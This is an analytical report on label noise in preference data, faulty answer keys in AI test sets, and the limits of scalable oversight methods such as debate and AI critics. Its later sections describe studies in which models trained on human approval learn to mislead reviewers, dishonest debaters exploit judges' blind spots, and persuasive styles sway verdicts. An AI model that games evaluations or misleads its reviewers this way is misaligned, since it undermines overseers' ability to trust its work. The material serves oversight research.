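The harm from a wrong preference depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If careful experts would prefer A 90 percent of the time, the gap between the scores is 2.2. If a share *ε* of the labels is reversed at random, the probability that a label favours A changes from P to ε + (1 − 2ε)P. With 20 percent of labels reversed, this probability falls from 90 to 74 percent, and the gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. The reward model still ranks A above B, but by a smaller margin.

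The developer can make up for random errors by collecting more labels. When two answers are close in quality, ranking them as reliably as with error-free labels takes about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, where ε is the share of labels flipped at random.

| Labels reversed at random | Gap the model learns | Labels needed, relative to error-free data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 8% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
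| 20% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 25 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 graded answers, one reviewer reduces the share of wrong items from 20 to 8 percent. This cuts the number of labels the developer needs from 2.8 to 1.4 times the number needed with error-free data. But if reviewing a label takes as long as producing it, each reviewed label costs twice as much, and the total cost is about the same. For random errors in training data, review may therefore be no better value than buying more unreviewed labels. Review becomes worthwhile if checking is quicker than labelling, or if the data will serve as a test set, where extra items do not make up for a wrong answer key.

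More labels don't help when annotators share a bias. Suppose annotators prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one 60 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher, and extra data will only make that ranking more certain. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including a preference for longer answers, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. A second annotator with the same tastes will confirm the first one's choice. Reviewers help most here if they check something the first annotator ignored, such as whether the longer answer's claims are true.

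Some apparent noise comes from the form that annotators fill in. Many projects use a rating scale with an even number of steps, so an annotator who finds two answers equally good still has to choose one. Anthropic's early work used eight steps from one answer to the other but, according to Lambert, reduced them to a binary choice for training, so a reluctant choice counted as much as a confident one. Consensus rules exaggerate preferences further. In the example with the doctors, keeping only unanimous labels from three doctors triples the gap that the reward model learns.

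There is little direct evidence on whether checking feedback improves the model that learns from it. The closest test is by Nie and colleagues, who trained an AI to decide whether a suspected error in a mathematical solution is real and serious. Their training examples included suspected errors in solutions known to be wrong. Some of these suspected errors may not be real, so they had another AI model, which could see the correct answer, judge each one five times. They kept an example only if at least three judgments confirmed a serious error. They then compared the resulting model with one trained without this check.

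| Test | Wrong solutions rejected without the check | With the check | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 84.8% | 89.6% | 4.8 |
| Hard2Verify | 82.6% | 83.2% | 0.6 |
| FirstProof-Eval | 60.0% | 62.3% | 2.3 |

In each test, the researchers set the threshold so that the AI rejected no more than 5 percent of the correct solutions. The check improved the results in all three tests, but only slightly. It helped the AI reject about three more of the 58 wrong solutions in the first test, about one more of 163 in the second, and about one more of 59 in the third. Nie and colleagues' margins of error cover only repeated sampling on the same solutions, so a new set of problems could give a different result. Because an AI checked the training data, the experiment can't show how much a human reviewer would have added.

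A developer could measure the value of human review by training one reward model on the original labels and another on the reviewed ones, then comparing the two models' accuracy on items with known answers. This needs no extra annotation of the training data, as long as the pipeline keeps the original labels when a reviewer changes them.

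## Audits of expert-reviewed AI test sets

A test set for AI models consists of questions and a way to mark the answers, such as a reference answer or a program that checks the AI's work. If experts reviewed the questions before release, a later audit shows some of what they missed. Auditors of four well-known test sets have mostly estimated that about 15 to 45 percent of items are faulty. One early estimate was 5 to 10 percent, and one audit that also counted minor faults and undecided cases reached 73 percent.

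Careless reviewing explains only part of this. Builders of difficult tests often keep the questions that AI models get wrong, and models are nearly always marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. This filtering raises the share of faulty questions, so reviewers have many more to remove than in an ordinary batch.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks based on real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. Hidden tests, mostly taken from the original repair, check whether the fix works. Some of these tests reject good solutions, so OpenAI hired developers to screen the tasks.

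OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen the tasks. They first had to pass a trial based on 50 carefully labelled tasks. Three developers then separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three raised a serious objection. This rule removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the published set. It acknowledged that the rule probably discarded some good tasks, but considered this acceptable in exchange for confidence in those that remained.

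Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best AI systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that between 5 and 10 percent of the whole test set was faulty, which they considered relatively low.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent) that the company re-examined. These were problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault that an engineer reported. Even if the other 362 problems in the set are all sound, 16 percent of the set is faulty.

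In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs take account of Python's type hints. Its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name chosen by the original programmer, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked features beyond those described. One description came from a single bug report about a function in a mathematics library, but the original repair fixed three separate bugs, and the tests checked all three.

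The first reviewers had been looking for this kind of fault, which their guidelines covered. OpenAI's 2024 announcement illustrated it with a test that required the exact wording of a warning message, which no solver could have guessed. But the reviewers lacked some of the later auditors' advantages. They did not necessarily know the projects whose code they were judging, and they worked before stronger AI models had produced large numbers of failed attempts that point to suspicious tests.

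The first review probably still caught most of the faults. It removed about 1,160 tasks, and at least 82 faulty ones reached the final set. If all the removed tasks were faulty, the three reviewers together found at most 93 percent of the faults. If only half were, they found at most 88 percent. Three reviewers would do about as well if each found 50 to 60 percent of the faults and their misses were independent. Experiments with single reviewers have produced similar individual rates. One in six of the published problems was faulty mainly because so much of the original material was faulty.

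### SWE-Bench Pro

In response to its audit, OpenAI recommended a newer and harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the set's 731 public tasks, which also come from the history of real software projects. This second audit is more useful as evidence about auditing than about the set's first review, because OpenAI had two groups judge the same tasks in different ways.

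An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the AI models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and explore the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish truly vague instructions from ones a competent programmer could resolve by following the project's conventions. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27 percent of the set.

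Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each flagged task. They had to judge it from the instructions, the tests and the original solution before reading the automated analysis, and they referred disagreements for further investigation. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34 percent. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent.

Part of the difference came from tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the whole set, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents and researcher. The engineers were also more likely to report several faults in one task. They judged each task before seeing the details of the automated analysis, but every task they received had been flagged, which gave them a reason to expect faults. OpenAI could have tested for this by mixing in some unflagged tasks. That would also have helped estimate how many broken tasks the filter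 had missed among the other 445.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3 percent of the 731 tasks and failed about 144. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected. Lenient tests would account for many of these passes. The model may have passed others because it had memorized the original repairs, which are public. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a memorized detail, that a later version of the software had introduced the setting the tests required.

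### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes them as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians". A typical problem would take a researcher in the right branch several hours, and the hardest would take days. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number.

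In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to review the problems thoroughly before it published corrected scores.

The final count was higher than the first estimate. In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42 percent of the set. The rate was similar in the three lower tiers, where Epoch corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems, and in the top tier, which contains research-level mathematics, where it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

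Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A sign error on the last line of a long solution would fit that description, because most of the mathematician's work would be right but the answer would be wrong. Such an error is hard to catch by reading for the main ideas, and solving the problem again could take a reviewer days. AI models can attempt every problem many times at much lower cost, so they are well suited to finding these errors.

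All the models scored higher on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed similar. The errors therefore distorted estimates of how good the models were at mathematics much more than they distorted comparisons between them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 2,500 questions on mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities, written by specialists from many fields. Each question first had to be too hard for several leading AI models, and then went through two rounds of human review. Reviewers had at most about five minutes to check a question and did not have to verify the answer completely.

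In five minutes, a reviewer can check that a question is clear and has a single short answer, but can rarely confirm the answer to a graduate-level problem designed to be difficult. The second round could improve the wording and remove weak questions, but a second reviewer with the same time limit would also be unable to confirm most answers.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. The Decoder reported the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. Phan and colleagues later audited the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with the published answer in about 18 percent of cases. Their figure for the whole exam was 15.4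 percent.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and written explanation. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, which highlighted questions where their answers strongly disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes.

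Two independent teams of experts then proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained undecided because the experts still disagreed, the questions relied on unstated assumptions, or nobody available knew enough about the subject.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips can round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the method itself guarantees acceptance when the models are identical. The writer clearly understood the subject,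 and a reviewer with five minutes might well have been impressed by the point about rounding.

### How keeping hard questions concentrates wrong answers

Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, have a wrong answer in the key. The test's builders want hard questions, so they keep only those where leading AI models' answers don't match the key. If the models can solve 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions also remain, as long as the models never give the same wrong answer as the key. Of the 240 remaining questions, 21 percent have a wrong key.

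This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation. If *w* is the share of wrong keys at the start and *s* is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then:

P(wrong key, given that the models fail) = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 questions as models improve.

| Sound questions that models solve | Questions kept | Kept questions with a wrong key |
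|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

The question writers are equally careful in every row. A builder who uses stronger models to select harder questions will get a worse set from the same writers unless the review also improves.

Models sometimes match a wrong key, which slightly weakens the effect. Seven models had matched the original key on 8 to 20 percent of the questions whose statement or answer Zhai and colleagues later revised. If models matched 15 percent of the wrong keys in the example, 18 percent of the kept questions would be faulty instead of 21 percent.

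Expert review must catch most of the wrong keys just to undo this. A reviewer who finds 60 percent of the 50 wrong keys, with no false alarms, leaves 20 among 210 questions, or 9.5 percent. Two blind reviewers who together miss a quarter of the errors, as in the earlier example with easy and hard errors, would leave 12 or 13 wrong keys among about 203 questions, or 6 percent. Even after two layers of fairly good review, the set would contain a slightly larger share of wrong keys than the writers' original questions. Reviewing all 1,000 questions before the selection would give the same result, but the experts would have to read four times as many.

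For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded AI answers to 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Answers to 98 of the questions had originally been marked wrong. The experts attributed 86 of these failures to errors in the test itself, four to the grading and only eight to the AI. After they excluded the 86 faulty questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, rose from 47 to 79 percent.

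Selection is also why the 59.4 percent from the SWE-bench Verified audit should not be applied to the other problems in that set. The auditors chose problems that o3 often failed. If these included all the faulty problems, o3 consistently solved 362 of the 418 sound ones, or 87 percent, and selecting its failures raised the share of faulty problems from 16 percent in the full set to 59 percent in the audited sample. Harbor-Index, the set of agent tasks whose review was described earlier, began with a similar filter, so its builders were right to expect broken tasks among the hard ones.

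### Why the audits disagree

Estimates for Humanity's Last Exam differ by a factor of almost five.

| Auditors | Questions | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
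| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Answer wrong or misleading | 29% |
| *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* | Physics, without images | Fault in the test behind a rejected answer | 43% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | Any repair, or undecided | 73% |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from how the experts' judgments are combined. Phan and colleagues' figure for biology, chemistry and health rises from 18 to 25 percent if an answer counts as disputed whenever one expert dissents. This closes more than half of the gap with FutureHouse using the same expert judgments. The 18 percent figure leaves out errors that only one expert noticed, while the 25 percent figure includes sound answers that one expert misjudged.

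The 73 percent is so high because Zhai and colleagues counted faults that don't affect a model's score, including many flawed explanations of correct answers. Their test results allow a rough estimate of how many repairs do affect scores. For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole exam was about 26 percent of the gain on the questions with a revised statement or answer. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, those revised questions make up about 26 percent of the exam. Some of these revisions only fixed notation, especially in computer science, so the share of questions with a wrong answer is probably smaller. This estimate is much closer to the other auditors' figures than 73 percent is.

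The undecided questions add another uncertainty, because a low count of confirmed errors in a subject may mean only that the auditors could not judge the answers. Zhai and colleagues settled nearly all the mathematics questions they did not accept at once, judging 60 percent of the answers right and 37 percent wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left around two thirds to three quarters of such answers undecided. The later physics auditors did attribute faults to specific questions, perhaps because they had more suitable experts or could use stronger models.

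OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified seems to have found more faults than Brand and Denain's mainly because it was more thorough. Brand and Denain judged 35 percent of their sample invalid, and OpenAI's engineers judged 59 percent of theirs faulty. Allowing for chance, Brand and Denain's sample of 40 is consistent with a true rate of 22 to 50 percent, but not 59. Their problems had defeated five AI systems, while OpenAI's were ones that a single older model had failed to solve reliably, so Brand and Denain's sample should, if anything, have contained more faults. They had also deliberately counted borderline cases to get an upper limit. OpenAI had at least six people search each problem and rechecked every objection. More reviewers usually find more faults, but they also raise more false alarms, and the recheck may have let some through.

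### What the audits leave uncertain

Most of these auditors began with questions that models had failed or that an automated filter had flagged. This saved a great deal of expert time but gave them little chance of finding faults that make a test too easy. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined successful attempts. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI must trigger a known security flaw in a program. The AI passes if its input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

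A crash does not prove that the AI found the intended flaw, because the repaired version may fix several flaws. In one test run, an AI passed 1,286 tasks, and Ding and Wu judged that it had triggered a different flaw in 89 of them. This happened even in 39 of the 1,052 passed tasks whose materials seemed to be in order. Auditors who looked only at failed attempts would have missed all these cases.

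Ding and Wu also checked the materials of every task, not just the suspicious ones, and found inconsistencies in 22 percent. These tasks came from records of past security flaws, so the figure does not measure how well an expert review pipeline works. It does show that audits can find high fault rates even when they do not select suspicious items.

Auditors also make mistakes. In CyberGym, an AI model assessed each task twice with the same instructions, and the two assessments agreed on 93 percent of tasks. Ding and Wu point out that the model could have made the same mistake both times, so they had people blindly recheck a sample of the agreed labels, which led to two corrections. Experts also re-audited the 107 tasks where the assessments differed, and in four cases they decided both assessments were wrong. Few of the other auditors checked their own work this way.

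Auditors who use AI models to look for errors may introduce mistakes that the models share. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, an auditor will look hard at the key and may wrongly change it to match. The models' scores would then rise, which would appear to confirm the change. Zhai and colleagues report that scores on their revised questions rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. This increase is weaker evidence for the revisions than it seems, because they used disagreement with AI models as one sign that a question was faulty. FutureHouse's comparison with published research is less exposed to this problem, although it also relied partly on AI.

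### From test questions to feedback data

An error rate of 16 or 42 percent in a test set is a poor estimate of the error rate in preference data. A test question can be faulty in several ways that a preference can't, for example when a hidden test contradicts the instructions. Most preference data also hasn't been filtered to keep only the items that models get wrong. But commercial annotators may have less time per item than the reviewers of a well-known test set.

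The results carry over much more directly to the reference answers, rubrics and automatic tests that developers use in training. Experts write these the same way they write test questions, and developers often want tasks that their current model can't yet do, so the selection effect applies in full. A wrong key may do little harm in training as long as the model never matches it, because every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the task. A test that is too lenient, or a key that repeats a common mistake, is more dangerous because it can reward the model for bad work.

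For preference data, a developer can use the selection effect to find more errors by having reviewers read only the labels that conflict with a reward model's choices. Suppose 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model picks the better answer 80 percent of the time whether or not the label is right. Its choices would differ from 64 of the wrong labels and 184 of the correct ones. About a quarter of these 248 labels would be wrong, compared with 8 percent of the whole batch. A reviewer who finds 60 percent of the errors would correct 38 labels in this set, but only 12 in a random sample of the same size.

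Reviewing only the labels that a reward model disagrees with misses errors where the model and the annotators share a bias. A model trained on labels that favour long answers will agree with a wrong label that favours a long answer, so the item will never reach a reviewer. The error rate among disagreements will also overstate the error rate of the whole batch, just as the 59.4 percent figure would if applied to all of SWE-bench Verified. Reviewing a small random sample as well would partly correct both problems.

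The audits are also good evidence that a review's design can limit what it finds. Five minutes was too short to verify a hard answer in Humanity's Last Exam, and another round of review would not have changed that. OpenAI's developers had a clear rubric, three separate judgements and a strict rule for removing tasks, and seem to have caught around nine in ten faults at best. The two sets are hard to compare because they cover different subjects and started with different numbers of errors, but the contrast fits the view that how reviewers check an item matters more than how many times it is reviewed.

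### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is one of the few fields where expert work can be audited with a method that does not overlook logical errors. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. This check catches false steps that a reader who is tired or trusts the author might miss, but people still have to make sure that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should.

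In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43 million lines of code.

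The work exposed many errors in the published articles, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and omitted conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for it, which they avoided by proving the theorem another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

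The count of 34 may be too low. Lean checks the new proof, not the old articles, so an agent that worked around a gap in an article might not have recorded it. Even so, the classification held up, and its record looks much better than that of the test sets.

These proofs had received a kind of review that no feedback project could provide. Mathematicians studied them for decades and built further results on them, so a false theorem had many chances to produce a noticeable contradiction. By contrast, perhaps three people have read a new test question, and no other results depend on its answer.

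Mathematicians may be no more careless when they write test questions than when they write articles. Much of the difference comes from the consequences of small mistakes. A misprint in a long proof usually leaves the theorem true, and an expert reader easily corrects it. If the misprint is in the final answer to a test question, the answer key is wrong, and every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong.

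## What the evidence implies for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. The main methods still rely on human judgements at some point, and they handle careless mistakes much better than mistakes that most judges would make. Layered review has the same weakness, so adding layers does not by itself make human feedback trustworthy on the hardest tasks. AI reviewers find many errors that people miss, but different models also tend to miss the same errors as each other, and people who use AI reviewers sometimes stop checking for themselves.

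### Where human judgements enter

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge. The simplest version keeps human feedback as the training signal but gives the annotator an AI assistant that points out possible faults. In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a model is safe. Human judges read the debate, or some output from it, and the developer rewards the models according to the verdict, so a wrong verdict rewards the model that defended the wrong answer.

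Researchers also need human judgements to score an oversight method, because the reference answers for hard tasks usually come from experts. If the experts are wrong on 10 percent of questions, a method that is always right scores 90 percent, while one that matches all the experts' answers, including their mistakes, scores 100 percent. Some tasks barely have a standard to score against because experts disagree so often. In the TASTE study, researchers comparing ordinary pairs of research proposals agreed only about half the time.

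### The argument from systematic error

The case against relying on more layers has three premises:

1. Oversight methods can average out random human errors, but not errors that most judges share.
2. Layered review mostly removes random errors and leaves the shared ones.
3. Shared errors are most common on the hardest tasks.

If all three are true, extra layers help least where oversight matters most.

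The first premise is the most secure. The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge as a source of answers with some randomness. A method can correct for random errors by asking repeatedly. If the judge is consistently wrong about something, asking again does not help, and the method has to reach its conclusion through different questions. For the same reason, extra training labels make up for random errors but not for a bias that all the annotators share.

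Judges' errors can matter even when they are rare. The post points out that if we assume judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, that share depends on which questions we count. Trained debaters choose what to ask, and they may steer towards the questions that people get wrong. Suppose judges are wrong on 1 percent of ordinary questions, and a dishonest debater can build its case on any one of 100 unrelated questions. The chance that judges are wrong about at least one of them is 63 percent.

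The post suggests a partial remedy in which one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, may overwrite the human's answers to a share ε of the questions. Alice can then win only if her argument would survive that many errors. This favours claims with several separate lines of support, but a true claim that depends on a few specialised questions could lose, because Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them. The method also needs a value for ε. In a reply to a reader, the post's author suggests estimating it by having larger and more expert teams answer some of the questions, or raising it until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly.

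According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), other formal work on debate often avoids the problem by treating human judgements as correct by definition. The paper's own method instead requires each user to supply two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these are 20 and 10 percent, a false claim gets through one round at most 30 percent of the time, and through five independent rounds at most about 0.2 percent. But if the 10 percent are claims that the person always misunderstands, about 10 percent of false claims get through however many rounds there are.

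The second premise is true of voting but only partly true of stacked review. If 70 percent of reviewers would miss an error, there is only a 4 percent chance that nine blind reviewers all miss it, but a 90 percent chance that most of them do, so a vote would usually let it through. A pipeline that investigates every objection therefore removes hard errors, but it also investigates many correct items. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 percent of correct items, 37 percent of correct items will attract at least one objection. Neither voting nor investigating every objection catches an error that every available reviewer would miss.

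### Breaking hard tasks into easier ones

The usual reply to the third premise is that a hard task need not involve hard judgements. An expert who cannot assess a 50-page proof as a whole may be able to check each step. Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case, since every step is simple enough for a machine to check.

Some faults do not lie in any single step, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut. In one example, a problem meant to test mathematical analysis can be solved by bisection, a routine numerical search. Every step is correct, but the solution uses none of the intended reasoning. When the researchers used a step-by-step checker to look for such shortcuts, only about 42 percent of the solutions it flagged actually took one.

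Someone also has to combine the results of the smaller checks. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to do this when the results are correlated. If a developer runs five independent tests for dangerous behaviour, each with a 20 percent chance of missing it, all five will miss it about 3 times in 10,000. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all five share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the developer will miss it at least 10 percent of the time, even if a careful reviewer has approved every test. The paper is about using AI to do safety research, where the tests may share methods, data and the AI model that designed them.

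Decomposition therefore weakens the third premise for tasks whose parts can be checked separately, such as proofs and many programs, but much less for judgements about what a body of evidence means.

### How judges go wrong in debates

Debate is supposed to help because each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgements across debates and consultancies (where a single AI argues for one answer). Judges who misread the debate or overlooked key evidence contributed to 25 of the errors in debates, and another judge might well have noticed what they missed. But most errors in debates came from poor arguments by the debater with the correct answer, mainly a bad choice of quotations. Extra judges would help less with these errors, because they would all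 read the same weak case.

A judge can also fail after hearing the right argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which an AI judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that debate helps people. Non-experts chose between two statements about little-known scientific developments, read an AI debate and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Consultancy made no clear difference. Even after the debate, 42 percent of the judges were wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

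Combining judges' votes raised accuracy further when some votes counted for more than others, from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A feedback project that has reviewers talk until they agree should therefore choose carefully which reviewers it groups together.

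Debaters can also gain votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim designed to anchor the reader. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to show which of the four worked. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary writing in these styles may have less effect. But a model trained to win debates would also tend to find the techniques that work.

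### AI reviewers

If AI critics miss different errors from people, they could catch errors that another layer of human review would miss. The first large test on real training data used CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and record them. The researchers then compared reviews by CriticGPT, by contractors from the pool that reviewed ChatGPT's work, and by contractors who edited a CriticGPT review.

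The model caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The programmers who planted the bugs had been asked to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, so the test did not favour the model. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software. The model also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors working with the model wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and made fewer false reports than the model alone.

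The same study provides one of the few measures of how often a second human reviewer finds errors in commercial feedback data. When one contractor had rated an answer "flawless", a second contractor working without AI help found a serious problem only 6 percent of the time. Contractors who read an objection from CriticGPT to such an answer found a serious problem 24 percent of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to. If it objected to half of the answers rated flawless, it would have revealed problems in 12 percent of all of them. Some contractors may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken objection. Even so, CriticGPT probably found problems that a second person would usually have missed.

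OpenAI later built an automated reviewer for everyday programming, which can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, since programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want a comment only if its expected value is positive:

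P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug would take up 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than one-third sure the bug is real. Trębacz and colleagues prefer to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms in training, where automated checks grade huge numbers of answers and nobody has to read each objection.

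A feedback project falls between these cases. The AI reviewer can be fairly sensitive if an adjudicator examines every objection, but not if objections automatically change the label.

Programmers changed their code in response to 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on code written by OpenAI's Codex and 53 percent of its comments on human code. These figures show that people found many comments useful, but they don't measure what share of the bugs the reviewer found. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer's detection rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human code as its computing time was reduced.

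*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a more recent study, suggests when a critic is worth adding. It tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. A critic helped the weaker judge in three pairs, mainly by reducing the judge's approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish that a critic helps under these conditions, but the rule is plausible and matches the evidence that a new human reviewer helps by knowing something the others do not.

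### Errors that persuade

Training on human approval rewards whatever reviewers approve, including errors they miss. The errors that remain in AI outputs are therefore selected for being hard to see, unlike the mistakes code inspectors look for. This selection can happen without any deception. If reviewers notice 90 percent of easy errors and 30 percent of hard ones, and the model learns to avoid the errors they notice, most of those that remain will be hard. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any a person would make, which reviewers have never learned to look for.

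In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story and ten to judge a program. They approved a much larger share of the wrong answers after the models were trained, though training had barely made the models more accurate.

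| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests people wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). The reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short excerpt, which in about 87 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They reran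 only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They still accept that optimising for human approval can encourage models to mislead.

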